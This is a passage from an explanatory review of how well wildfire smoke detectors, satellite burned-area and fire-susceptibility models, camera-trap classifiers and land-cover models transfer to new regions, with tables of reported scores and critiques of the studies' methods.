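Methods for improving a detector may not transfer either. The PyroNear team built a second detector that analyzes a sequence of images. It first runs YOLOv8 with a very low alarm threshold to detect faint smoke, which also produces many false detections. It then follows each marked area over several frames and classifies it as smoke or not.

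On PyroNear's own videos, this raised recall from 0.529 to 0.578 and barely changed precision, which went from 0.920 to 0.912. The average time to detect a fire fell from 1 minute 46 seconds to 1 minute 5 seconds. On another 38 sequences, most of them from the Southern Californian FIgLib collection, the average delay rose from 0.76 to 1.18 minutes. Delays varied widely from fire to fire, so this increase may be partly due to chance. Still, a team that had seen only the results on PyroNear's videos would have wrongly expected earlier alarms on the other sequences.

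The team lists the delay for each of the 38 sequences, which allows a rough comparison by place. The single-image detector took an average of 1.3 minutes to detect smoke in the 23 sequences from FIgLib. It had no recorded delay in the other 15, four of which came from PyroNear's own cameras. The FIgLib fires may have been farther away, or the people who timed them may have been quicker to spot the first smoke. With only 15 sequences from elsewhere, the difference is weak evidence that detection speed depends on region.

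### Eight networks with similar scores at home

The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of data. Hamdan and colleagues trained eight networks on their Global Wildfire Prevention Dataset (GWFP) and ran the FlameVision test mentioned earlier on each. The table compares the networks' scores on FlameVision, a public dataset of 8,600 images, with their scores on new GWFP images. "HTE" marks the networks with the researchers' own modification, a mathematical step that mixes information from across the image.

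| Network | F1 on GWFP | F1 on FlameVision | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTE-ResNet50 | 0.951 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| ResNet18 | 0.949 | 0.630 | 0.319 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.945 | 0.612 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50 | 0.944 | 0.819 | 0.125 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.929 | 0.852 | 0.077 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.924 | 0.772 | 0.152 |
| HTE-ResNet50, 3D version | 0.924 | 0.874 | 0.050 |
| HTE-ResNet18 | 0.910 | 0.815 | 0.095 |

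The best and worst networks' scores differed by only 0.041 on GWFP but by 0.262 on FlameVision. ResNet18 and Swin Transformer came second and third on GWFP but did worst on FlameVision, so a team that chose between these networks by their GWFP scores could easily have picked one that transferred badly.

These drops can't be converted into transfer losses without a target reference score. But all eight networks were tested on the same FlameVision images, and one scored 0.874, so the difficulty of the images can't explain why ResNet18 scored 0.244 less. Much of that gap must come from how ResNet18 learned from GWFP.

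The exact F1 scores need some caution. On FlameVision, Swin Transformer had an accuracy of 82.1 per cent and an F1 of 0.612. If F1 refers to the fire class, both figures can be right only if less than a third of the test images show fire or smoke. But Hamdan and colleagues report that FlameVision has 5,000 smoke images and 3,600 without fire, which makes 58 per cent smoke. They may have tested on a different mix or calculated F1 in another way. The two models with the lowest F1 scores, Swin Transformer and ResNet18, also had the lowest accuracy, with ResNet18 at 82.3 per cent.

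### Whether the datasets stand for regions

When a model is trained on GWFP and tested on FlameVision, the result is hard to interpret as a test of moving between regions. GWFP combines images from HPWREN, a camera network in Southern California, with others from Bilkent University in Turkey, and its scenes come from several parts of the world. Hamdan and colleagues describe FlameVision as a mixture of indoor and outdoor scenes, including surveillance footage, but the title of the dataset's publication calls its pictures aerial imagery. Under either description, the camera's viewpoint probably changes along with the place.

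Datasets can also overlap. Hamdan and colleagues left the MIVIA and FLAME2 datasets out of their cross-dataset test because both contain HPWREN images, as GWFP does. If a detector has trained on a camera's view, testing it on the same view in another dataset will overstate how well the detector transfers. FIgLib's images also come from HPWREN, so anyone planning a test with Californian data needs to compare camera names and dates as well as dataset names.

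Many older fire datasets have no clear region at all. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years*, list 29 datasets and how their creators obtained the images:

| How the creators obtained the images | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Took all of them from existing datasets or the internet | 12 |
| Collected all of them | 9 |
| Collected some and took others from existing sources | 6 |
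| Generated them artificially | 2 |

At least 11 of the datasets came from search engines. For these, the review lists the location only as "rural" or "urban", with no country. A search for pictures of forest fires can return both Canadian conifers and Portuguese eucalypts without identifying where each picture was taken. Three of the search-engine collections have exactly 1,900 images each, so it would be wise to check them for shared pictures before using one to test a model trained on another.

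Some entries in the review name a place. The two older FLAME datasets show fires in Arizona, FLAME3 covers Oregon and Florida, and D-Fire is mainly from Brazil. But the FLAME images come from drones, while D-Fire mixes viewpoints and includes pictures from the internet, so comparing FLAME with D-Fire would again not separate the effect of vegetation from that of viewpoint.

Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues also ran standard models, including YOLOv8, on several of the datasets to compare how well each supports generalisation. The comparison can help a team choose training data, but it can't measure the effect of region when a dataset's location is listed only as "rural wildfire".

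Han, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Multi-Scene Fire and Smoke Detection*, organised their collection by type of scene. It has 12,586 images of 2,731 scenes, including 96 fires in commercial districts and 38 at volcanoes. To compare training datasets, they built a common test set from images drawn at random from every dataset's test set. Each detector was therefore tested on some images from its own source as well as images from the others. A good score shows that a detector can handle a variety of scenes, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would work in a region that contributed nothing to its training.

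SmokeBench's results for general-purpose models come only from Southern California, so they don't compare regions. Even with test images from Australia or Chile, it would be hard to attribute a drop in performance to the change of region, because people outside OpenAI and Google don't know which regions supplied the training images for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models could still be useful in a new region, and newer ones may well perform better, but a team would have to judge them by their recall and false alarm rate there.

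### How much of the loss comes from vegetation

None of these experiments measures the effect of vegetation separately. The transfer loss of 0.073 from Nemo to PyroNear reflects differences in vegetation, plume sizes, cameras, labels and the number of training images. The vegetation effect could be larger than 0.073, because some differences can offset others. If unfamiliar vegetation lowered the Nemo detector's score by 0.15 and better training images raised it by 0.08, the measured loss would be about 0.07.

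The results show that a detector can lose far more performance than this without leaving the western United States. So when a detector does badly in a new country, it makes sense to compare plume sizes before attributing the problem to vegetation. One person can measure the bounding boxes around smoke in a few hundred images from each region in a day or two, and a large difference in size would be a good reason to expect missed smoke.

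There is also weak evidence that detectors lose little performance in a new country when plume sizes are similar. The Fuego detector scored 0.584 on PyroNear, a transfer loss of only 0.017. But PyroNear contains images from France, Spain and the United States, and the 2024 table combines them in one score. The detector's recall on PyroNear was 0.522, which is about what it would be if the detector found 80 per cent of the plumes in one half of the test set and only 24 per cent in the other. Separate scores for the three countries would show whether recall differed between them.

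The Californian detector near Canberra could be a better test of the effect of vegetation than the Nemo and Fuego pair if its training images came from SmokeSeg, where small smoke is about as common as in the Australian images. Handheld cameras and planned burns could still cause part of any drop in performance.

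## What tests of satellite burned-area models show

Unlike in the smoke-camera tests, the lens and viewing distance in satellite tests don't change from region to region, because the same few satellites photograph California, Greece and Australia from the same height. Vegetation, season, weather and labels still change.

Two studies from September 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well satellite models transfer to new regions. Both use TESSERA, a model that summarises a year of radar and optical images of each 10-metre square of land as an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers. Researchers can download these embeddings and train a much smaller model on them. In one study, a small model trained on fires in the United States mapped European fires with an F1 score of 0.882. In the other, models trained on fires in Greece and Spain lost much of their accuracy on a fire in another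 region.

The model in the first study marks land that has already burned, using embeddings from the year of the fire. The model in the second study predicts which land will burn, using only embeddings from the year before, so it does not detect fire.

### Mapping European fires with models trained in the United States

In *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping*, Knezevic, Atzberger and colleagues (2026) trained a small U-Net, a neural network that labels each pixel using information from that pixel and those around it. They trained it on 793 square tiles, 15 km on a side, covering US fires from 2018 to 2021. They then ran it, without further training, on 88 fires from 2024 and 2025 in ten European countries. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service, which maps disasters for the European Union, had already outlined these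 fires.

The F1 of 0.882 is calculated over all pixels together, while the average F1 per fire was 0.829. The same type of model scored 0.896 on US tiles excluded from its training. The difference between 0.896 and 0.882 does not measure transfer loss, because nobody trained a comparable model on European fires.

The two scores also come from areas with different shares of burned land. The US tiles have about seven unburned pixels for each burned one. In Europe, the researchers scored only a rectangle reaching 1 km beyond each fire, where the burned share is probably higher. A model that finds 90 per cent of burned pixels and wrongly marks 2 per cent of unburned ones has an F1 of 0.88 if an eighth of the area has burned, and 0.93 if 40 per cent has. The rectangles may therefore have raised the European score.

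The European labels had the opposite effect because each Copernicus outline covers only one fire, while an annual embedding can record every fire that year. The model scored below 0.6 on six fires. Satellite images showed that it had correctly marked other burned land nearby, but the scoring counted those pixels as errors.

A second experiment tested the model away from known fires. Knezevic and colleagues trained a copy on the 696 tiles outside California and used it to map burned area across the whole state for 2021. California was thus a held-out region for the small model, although TESSERA had been trained on unlabelled images from around the world.

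The Californian map included 97 per cent of the burned area in the official records. It detected 92.7 per cent of fires between 40 and 405 hectares, while MCD64A1, a global map with 500-metre pixels, detected 23.5 per cent. But the new map also contained 2,713 burned patches that touched no recorded fire. The researchers inspected the 50 largest and found that 22 were real fires missing from the records and 28 were not fires. These false detections clustered in the snowy southern Sierra Nevada and the hills around Los Angeles, with others on farmland. Every training tile was centred on a fire, so the training data probably included too few examples of other changes in such places. A test confined to rectangles around known fires would miss most errors of this kind.

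Recall also depends on when in the year a fire starts. TESSERA's embeddings cover January to December, so a fire in November leaves only a few weeks of images that show the burn. After adjusting for fire size, severity, land cover and other differences, the researchers estimated the U-Net's recall at 0.85 for fires that started 180 days before the end of the year and 0.64 for those that started 60 days before. In southern Australia, where the fire season can run across the new year, a model moved from elsewhere could miss burned land for this reason even if it had no trouble with eucalypts. The researchers suggest moving the 12-month window but did not test this. The embedding is also not available until the year is over, so this method can't help during a fire.

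A year earlier, *Deep Learning-Based Burned Area Mapping Using Bi-Temporal Siamese Networks* (Seydi, 2025) tested the same move with Google's AlphaEarth embeddings, which represent each pixel with 64 numbers per year. Seydi's network compares the embeddings from before and after a fire. He trained it on US fires and tested it on 17 European ones, where F1 averaged 0.735 but ranged from 0.399 to 0.932.

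The errors included both false detections and missed burns. On a fire in Central Macedonia, Greece, the network found 97 per cent of the burned pixels, but only 35 per cent of the pixels it marked had burned. On a fire in southern Albania, 90 per cent of the marked pixels had burned, but the network found only 37 per cent of the burned pixels. Seydi attributes many of the false detections to harvested fields, bare soil and shadows, and many of the misses to light burning and quick regrowth. He based these explanations on the maps and did not test them separately. Some of the false detections may also be other fires from the same year, as in the TESSERA study.

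Knezevic and colleagues' US-trained TESSERA model averaged 0.828 on the same 17 fires. AlphaEarth also scored lower than TESSERA on US tiles (0.751 versus 0.896, with the same small U-Net and one year of embeddings), so its lower score on these fires doesn't show that it transfers worse.

### Predicting which land will burn

Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, asked whether land that burned in a wildfire already looked different from its surroundings the year before. They began with four fires from 2023: Rhodes and Evros in Greece, Cáceres in mainland Spain, and Tenerife, a volcanic Spanish island in the Atlantic. For each fire, they sampled 5,000 burned pixels and 15,000 unburned pixels from the surrounding land, at least 500 metres outside the mapped burn.

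They described each pixel in several ways, using only data from before the fires. Two of the descriptions were the TESSERA and AlphaEarth embeddings for 2022. A simpler one summarised three vegetation and moisture indices over the same year, including the normalised burn ratio.

For each description, the researchers trained a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the description by a weight and adds up the results:

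score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers that describe the pixel, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Training changes only the weights and the constant, not the embeddings. The AUC measures how well these scores rank pixels that later burned above those that did not.

To get a target reference score, the researchers divided the land around each fire into blocks 5 km wide, trained a probe on about four-fifths of the blocks and tested it on the rest. Keeping each block whole limits how much a probe can gain from near-identical neighbouring pixels. Each fire had only 39 to 90 blocks, so the score depended on how they were split between training and testing, and the researchers averaged it over 21 splits. They then trained a probe on the other three fires and tested it on the same blocks.

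For each target fire, the table lists the AUC from local training, the AUC from training on the other three fires, and the transfer loss.

| Description and training | Rhodes | Evros | Cáceres | Tenerife | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESSERA, local training | 0.825 | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.958 | 0.865 |
| TESSERA, other three fires | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.690 |
| TESSERA, transfer loss | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.165 | 0.176 |
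| AlphaEarth, local training | 0.746 | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.854 |
| AlphaEarth, other three fires | 0.606 | 0.681 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.707 |
| AlphaEarth, transfer loss | 0.140 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| Vegetation indices, local training | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.750 | 0.887 | 0.765 |
| Vegetation indices, other three fires | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.662 | 0.831 | 0.711 |
| Vegetation indices, transfer loss | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.055 |

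Both embeddings beat the indices on every fire with local training, but all three averaged about 0.70 with training from elsewhere. Choosing TESSERA for its local scores would therefore have gained nothing in a new region. A shortage of training data can't explain the loss, because the probes trained elsewhere had about 59,000 labelled pixels, compared with about 16,000 for the local ones.

A model's score depends partly on which unburned land is used for comparison. On Tenerife, nearly all the burned land was pine forest, while the unburned sample included bare lava, buildings and coast. With local training, land-cover class alone gave an AUC of 0.81, so the high scores there partly reflect how easily a model can tell forest from lava. The unburned samples also differ from fire to fire, which may explain some of the transfer loss.

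In an extra test, the researchers added the number of cloud-free images of each pixel to the indices and replaced the linear probe with a set of decision trees. The trees, trained on the other three fires, scored 0.34 on Cáceres, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. They had used the image counts as a shortcut, and Cáceres had nearly twice as many cloud-free images as the Greek fires.

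### Why the probes failed on other fires

Stark and colleagues compared what the probes had learned by measuring the angle between their weight vectors. The cosine of this angle is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between each fire's own TESSERA probe and the one trained on the other three fires was 0.12 to 0.22 (77 to 83 degrees), so the two probes used the embedding in almost unrelated ways.

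The angle alone is weak evidence, because when the inputs overlap, very different weights can produce similar scores. The index probes for Cáceres had a cosine of −0.25, yet the probe from the other fires still had an AUC of 0.676 there. The researchers therefore split each local vector w into a part that points along the other fires' vector s, scaled to length 1, and a remainder r:

r = w − (w · s)s

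On Rhodes, scoring pixels with the full local probe gave an AUC of 0.843. The shared direction s alone gave 0.594 and the rest of the probe alone gave 0.837, so nearly all of the probe's accuracy came from what was specific to Rhodes.

Some of the loss came from fitting the source fires too closely. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised TESSERA's average on unseen fires from 0.69 to 0.73, about level with the indices. But elsewhere the paper says tuning this penalty changed scores by at most 0.02, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

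The embeddings contained the information needed in the new region, but probes trained on other regions used it wrongly. The researchers tested this by training probes on a few labelled blocks from the target fire. With eight blocks, TESSERA beat the indices trained on the same blocks by 0.12 AUC on Rhodes and 0.04 on each of the other fires. Eight blocks hold roughly 2,000 to 4,000 of the sampled pixels, but training on them gave a higher AUC than training on the 59,000 pixels from other regions.

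Adding the 59,000 outside pixels to eight or more local blocks made the TESSERA probe worse on every fire, by up to 0.10 with sixteen blocks. With eight blocks, the outside pixels outnumbered the local ones by at least 14 to 1 on average, so they probably dominated the training. Giving each local pixel more weight might have reduced the loss in performance, but the researchers do not report trying it.

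These labels exist only after the target fire has burned, so a team trying to predict that fire would need labels from an earlier fire nearby instead.

### A forecast for the following year

Stark and colleagues tried this with two fires in Attica, the region around Athens. One burned on Mount Parnitha in August 2023 and the other around Varnavas, 12 km away, in August 2024. They trained a probe on the Parnitha fire with embeddings from 2022, then applied it to the land around Varnavas with embeddings from 2023 to try to predict the second fire. All the data and labels therefore predated the Varnavas fire.

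| Training fires | TESSERA, AUC on Varnavas | Indices, AUC on Varnavas |
|---|---|---|
| Parnitha | 0.772 | 0.649 |
| Evros | 0.628 | 0.790 |
| Four fires in other regions | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Parnitha and those four | 0.783 | 0.771 |
| Varnavas itself | 0.812 | 0.814 |

The TESSERA probe from Parnitha reached 0.772, a transfer loss of 0.040, while those trained on single fires in other regions lost between 0.091 and 0.183. The researchers conclude that one mapped fire can be used to forecast which land in the same region is susceptible to later fires, but that a region without one "cannot borrow a model from elsewhere".

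The table doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. TESSERA scored 0.765 when trained on four distant fires together, almost as high as when trained on the neighboring fire. The simple indices scored 0.772 either way. They did better still when trained on Evros alone, although a team could not have known in advance that Evros would be the best source.

All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The Varnavas fire had only 20 blocks, and the table uses one division of them. Across 21 divisions, the local TESSERA probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.092. In the reverse test, which trained on Varnavas to predict Parnitha, TESSERA's score fell by 0.29. One pair of fires can't show whether a nearby fire is usually a good source of training data.

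The forecast only ranks land inside an area that Copernicus mapped because a fire had broken out there, so it doesn't predict that a fire would start near Varnavas. Stark and colleagues say nobody should use these probes for operational risk assessment.

Stark and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Australia. In a 2026 study, Zhuang and colleagues used AlphaEarth embeddings to map wildfire susceptibility in Victoria. Models using these embeddings transferred to two nearby regions substantially better than models based on physical variables.

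### Recognising a burn and predicting one

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that burning changes land in much the same way everywhere, but which land burns depends on the place. Severe fires in Oregon and Greece both replace green leaves with char and bare soil, and an embedding from that year can record the change. But where a fire spreads depends on where it starts, the wind, the terrain and firefighting. One fire may burn pines and stop at a lava field, while another burns scrub and leaves pines a few kilometres upwind untouched. A probe trained on the first fire will associate pines with burning, which is wrong for the second. This is concept shift, because similar land has a different label in the new region.

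Seydi's US-trained network mapped the Varnavas fire afterwards with an F1 of 0.922. Before the fire, a probe trained 12 km away ranked parts of the same landscape by how likely they were to burn, with an AUC of only 0.772. The two measures aren't comparable, but the tests illustrate the difference between recognising a burn scar and predicting where one will appear.

An experiment by Knezevic and colleagues bears directly on this explanation. For 1,282 fire-tile pairs, they took equal numbers of burned and unburned pixels and had an algorithm sort the embeddings into two groups without using the labels. They then measured how well the groups matched the burned and unburned pixels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

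| Embeddings from | TESSERA, median agreement | AlphaEarth, median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The year before the fire | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The year of the fire | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| The year after | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The burn was the most obvious division in most of the TESSERA embeddings from the year of the fire. Embeddings from the year before mainly reflected land cover, which matched the future burn only loosely. Stark and colleagues had to work with embeddings like these earlier ones. The low AlphaEarth figure also helps explain why Seydi's network needed two years of embeddings and still did worse than TESSERA.

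This experiment supports the explanation but doesn't test transfer, because the algorithm sorted each tile separately. The two studies also differ in other ways that could matter, such as one using a U-Net and the other a linear probe. But Knezevic and colleagues also trained a linear model on embeddings from the year of the fire, and it reached an F1 of 0.781 on held-out US tiles. One set of weights could therefore recognise burns in many places, so the U-Net can't be the whole reason.

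The number of training fires is harder to rule out. The US tiles contain 1,162 fires, while each transferred probe in the main experiment was trained on at most three. Training on three source fires instead of one raised the average AUC on unseen fires by about 0.01 for TESSERA and 0.08 for AlphaEarth. A probe trained on hundreds of fires might learn a rule about vulnerable land that holds in many regions.

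A better test, which neither study ran, would keep the fires, blocks and probes from the Greek and Spanish study but use embeddings from the year of each fire. If the explanation is right, most of the transfer loss should disappear.

The TESSERA U-Net missed 0.1 per cent of severely burned pixels in the US tiles but 10.8 per cent of lightly burned ones. A region where fires mostly burn lightly will therefore be harder to map, and some of that difficulty would remain even after training the model on local data.

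### Savanna, boreal and tropical fires

Greece, Spain and Portugal account for 68 of the 88 European fires in the TESSERA test, and 97 of the 793 training tiles came from California, much of which has a similar climate. The model was therefore tested on a different continent, but often in a biome that was already in its training data. The Greek and Spanish prediction study covers only Mediterranean landscapes and one Atlantic island.

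Huppertz, Nakalembe and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to go further in *Using transfer learning to study burned area dynamics*. They wanted to map fires around refugee settlements in the West Nile region of northern Uganda, where farmers use fire to manage land but few ground records exist. They trained a U-Net on Portuguese fires from 2016 because parts of Portugal are also semi-arid. The model reached an average F1 of 0.661 on other Portuguese images.

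The network marked a great deal of burned land in a Ugandan scene where MCD64A1 showed almost none. It may have found small farm fires that MCD64A1's 500-metre pixels can't show, or mistaken ordinary fields for burns. Huppertz and colleagues planned to check the maps against hand-labelled images from Uganda, but their paper gives no score for the region.

In 2023, Sdraka and colleagues also used a model trained on FLOGA, their collection of Greek fires, to map that year's Evros fire, which burned two years after the newest training images were taken. The map looked close to the one from Copernicus, but they gave no score for it. They expected that moving the model to other Mediterranean countries would take little effort and thought that Canada and Australia might need a more elaborate method, but they tested neither idea.

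None of these five studies gives a separate score for savanna, boreal or tropical fires, though the section on adapting models covers a fine-tuning test that used boreal fires. Annual embeddings are likely to work poorly for savanna fires because grass can regrow within weeks. African savannas north of the equator also burn mainly between about November and February, so many fires there fall in the part of the year when TESSERA's recall was lowest. The European F1 of 0.882 is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would perform in northern Uganda.

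## What tests on camera traps and land-cover models show

Camera traps and land-cover maps allow cleaner comparisons than most tests of fire models. With camera traps, researchers can test a model on species from its training data photographed against new backgrounds. Land-cover datasets include labelled images from every major biome, so researchers can train a model on one biome and test it on the others.

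### The same animals at new cameras

Camera traps became a standard case of distribution shift after *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a classifier on ten cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on nine others in the same region. At the ten training cameras, they used images from even-numbered days for training and odd-numbered days for testing, so both sets covered the same seasons. The overall mix of species was similar at the seen and unseen cameras, so label shift probably explains little of the difference in error. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, excluding empty images.

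| What the classifier received | Error at seen cameras | Error at unseen cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Animal cropped out of the image | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |
| Cropped animal, using the most confident answer in each burst of images | 7.1 | 15.8 | 8.7 |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the difference, but the classifier still made more than twice as many errors at unseen cameras as at seen ones. Some of these errors probably came from relying on the background, but lighting and equipment also differed between cameras. For example, some cameras used infrared at night, while others used a white flash.

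More images from the same ten cameras helped only a little. Accuracy on cropped animals at unseen cameras was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a classifier needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error at unseen cameras as it did with 500 at seen ones. That estimate comes from lines that fit the data loosely, so the factor of 20 is very approximate.

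The iWildCam task in *WILDS* repeated the test on a larger scale, with 182 species and more than 200 training cameras. Koh and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 47.0 per cent on new images from the training cameras and 31.0 per cent on images from unseen cameras. They divided the cameras at random, so the two groups should be about equally difficult, and the 16-point gap is a reasonable estimate of transfer loss. But a random split can also put cameras from the same project in both groups, so the result measures transfer to new sites and not necessarily to new regions.

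They then tried three training methods meant to help models generalise. Each uses the knowledge of which camera took each image.

| Training method | What it does | Macro F1 at unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average error over all images | 31.0 |
| CORAL | Penalises differences between cameras in the statistics of the network's internal features | 32.8 |
| Group DRO | Concentrates on the camera with the highest error | 23.9 |
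| IRM | Penalises features that need a different final classifier for each camera | 15.1 |

CORAL's gain of 1.8 points is small, given that repeated runs of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.3. The other two methods did much worse than ordinary training. Across all ten datasets in *WILDS*, the only clear improvement was on a collection of online comments.

These experiments explain why camera-trap researchers now test on unseen sites, but their scores are a poor guide to current models.

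### Finding the animal before naming it

The 2018 study also trained detectors, which drew a box round each animal without naming it. Their scores fell much less at new cameras. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was about 77 per cent at cameras seen in training and 71 per cent at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each burst of images, both figures rose to about 85 per cent.

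*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a working method that uses separate models to find animals and to identify their species. The general detector is trained on images from many parts of the world, and the classifier is trained on labelled images from the local project. Animals' outlines against their surroundings are similar across regions, so the detector can learn from every project's images and can find species that were not in its training data. The classifier sees mainly the cropped animal and needs to distinguish only the local species.

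In Idaho, the general detector let the wildlife agency skip an estimated 80 per cent of its images, most of them empty. Average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across the state's regions, although that version of the detector had not been trained on any camera-trap images with snow. It sometimes mistook branches and rocks for animals, and the researchers reduced these errors by deleting any detection that stayed in the same position for many frames. They had not finished training the local classifier, so the trial is evidence only for the detection half of the method.

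Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four models on 31,131 images from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA combines a general detector, MegaDetector, with a classifier that identifies 33 kinds of African animal and was trained on images from elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. SpeciesNet also has two stages, but its classifier covers more than 2,000 labels worldwide. The other two, both YOLO models, find and name animals in a single step and were trained on the same images as the DeepFaune-SSA classifier.

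| Model | Images in which it found an animal | Images with the correct species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA: two stages, regional classifier | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet: two stages, global classifier | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x: one stage, regional | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x: one stage, regional | 75.5% | 54.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA scored between 89 and 91 per cent in all three habitats. There is no comparable model trained on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi to provide a reference score, but accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the transfer loss on these images is at most 9.9 points.

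The single-step models found no animal in about a quarter of the images. When they did find one, they named it correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for DeepFaune-SSA. This supports dividing the job into two stages, but the division isn't the only reason for the better results. MegaDetector was trained on millions of images from many projects, and the DeepFaune-SSA classifier started from a large pretrained network. The two stages also take longer, at 3.2 seconds per image on an ordinary processor compared with 0.7 for YOLOv10x.

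SpeciesNet's low score of 53 per cent has a different cause. It named a species in only 57 per cent of the images, and 94 per cent of those names were correct. In another 32 per cent, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because a ranger who had asked for buffalo alerts would not receive one. SpeciesNet would have scored far higher in a survey that only needed to separate antelopes from carnivores.

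### Species that the model has never seen

A new region often has new species as well as new backgrounds, and the two problems need different solutions. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tested models on both problems at once, using a region with a different list of species. The paper describes the dataset as the first designed for this purpose.

A team can separate the two effects by scoring the species that occur in both regions on their own. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent accurate in its source region and 60 per cent accurate in the target region, where a quarter of the images show species that it has never seen. It gets all of those wrong and is 80 per cent accurate on the rest. The drop of 30 points then divides as follows:

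0.30 = (0.25 × 0.90) + (0.75 × 0.10) = 0.225 + 0.075

Of the 30 points lost, 22.5 come from species missing from the training data, and only new labels for those species can recover that loss. The other 7.5 points come from everything else that changed, including the background. A team that looked only at the total might spend its money on varied backgrounds and recover very little.

Conversely, a model may have labels for species that don't live in the target region. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, although neither species appears in the three test datasets. Limiting the model to a local species list would rule out these labels, but its next choice might also be wrong.

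Fergus tested DeepFaune-SSA only on images of animals it had a class for, apart from a few close relatives that he scored by genus. The 90.1 per cent result is therefore good evidence that the model works with new backgrounds, but little evidence of how it performs on unseen species or how often it detects animals in empty images.

### When the mix of species changes

Even when two regions share species, the common species in one may be rare in the other. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) compared this difference with models' loss of accuracy, using about 7.3 million plant photographs taken by volunteers in western North America. The researchers tested each model only on species in its training data, so unseen species did not affect the results.

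They measured the difference in species frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the shares of each species in the two places and m is the average of p and q, the distance is:

√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 when each species makes up the same share of the photographs in both places, and 1 when the places have no species in common. If one plant makes up 90 per cent of the photographs in one place and 10 per cent in the other, and a second plant makes up the rest, the distance is 0.73. The distances below are slightly lower than the raw values because the researchers subtracted the distance between each model's training and test images.

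| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in species frequencies | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Washington | 0.28 | 8.9 |
| California | Baja California (state) | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| California | Nevada | 0.76 | 14.2 |
| California | British Columbia | 0.79 | 29.1 |
| California | Baja California Sur | 0.88 | 39.9 |

Sierra and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell less in all their comparisons than the change in species frequencies would suggest. This is encouraging, but a distance of 0.79 and a fall of 29 percentage points are in different units, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that the fall is small. A fall of 39.9 points would still make a model useless for many purposes. Some of the falls may be exaggerated, however, because different photographs of the same plant could appear in both the training and test images, which would raise the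 scores in the source region.

A comparison within the same dataset gives firmer grounds for optimism. One model was trained on photographs from places that people had heavily modified, and another on photographs from wilderness. On wilderness photographs of common species, the first model was right 66.5 per cent of the time and the second 34.8 per cent. The first had about fifty times as many training images, which more than made up for the mismatch in location. On the rarest species, the second model did better, at 18.1 per cent against 10.8 per cent for the first.

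### Fourteen biomes tested against one another

Fuller, Millard and Green (2022) ran the most systematic comparison of land-cover models across biomes in *Transfer Learning with Pretrained Remote Sensing Transformers*. They started with SatViT-V2, a network they had pretrained on 1.3 million unlabelled satellite images. They trained a separate copy on each of 14 biomes, using images in which experts had labelled pixels as one of nine classes, such as trees, crops or water. They then tested every copy on all 14 biomes.

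The diagonal of the table shows each copy's accuracy on its own biome, which is the reference score for that column. The other 182 cells show accuracy on other biomes. Averaging those cells by row shows which biomes were good sources of training data, and averaging them by column shows which were difficult targets.

| | Highest average accuracy, % | Lowest average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| As source | Temperate broadleaf and mixed forest, 67.7; temperate conifer forest, 65.8; temperate grassland, 65.8 | Tundra, 43.1; Mediterranean woodland and scrub, 57.1; montane grassland, 59.4 |
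| As target | Tropical moist forest, 75.9; temperate broadleaf and mixed forest, 69.6; tropical conifer forest, 67.9 | Montane grassland, 48.8; tundra, 50.2; desert, 54.6 |

A low average for a target doesn't necessarily mean a large transfer loss. Tundra may have done poorly as a source partly because it had the fewest training images, with 160 tiles compared with 214 to 353 for the other biomes.

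In tropical conifer forest, tropical savanna and Mediterranean woodland, a copy trained on another biome scored higher than the local copy. This doesn't prove that the other biome's images were better for training, because the two copies were tested on different sets of images. The researchers tested each local copy on the fifth of its biome's tiles that they had kept out of training, but tested the outside copies on all of the biome's tiles. For tropical conifer forest, that fifth was only about 43 tiles.

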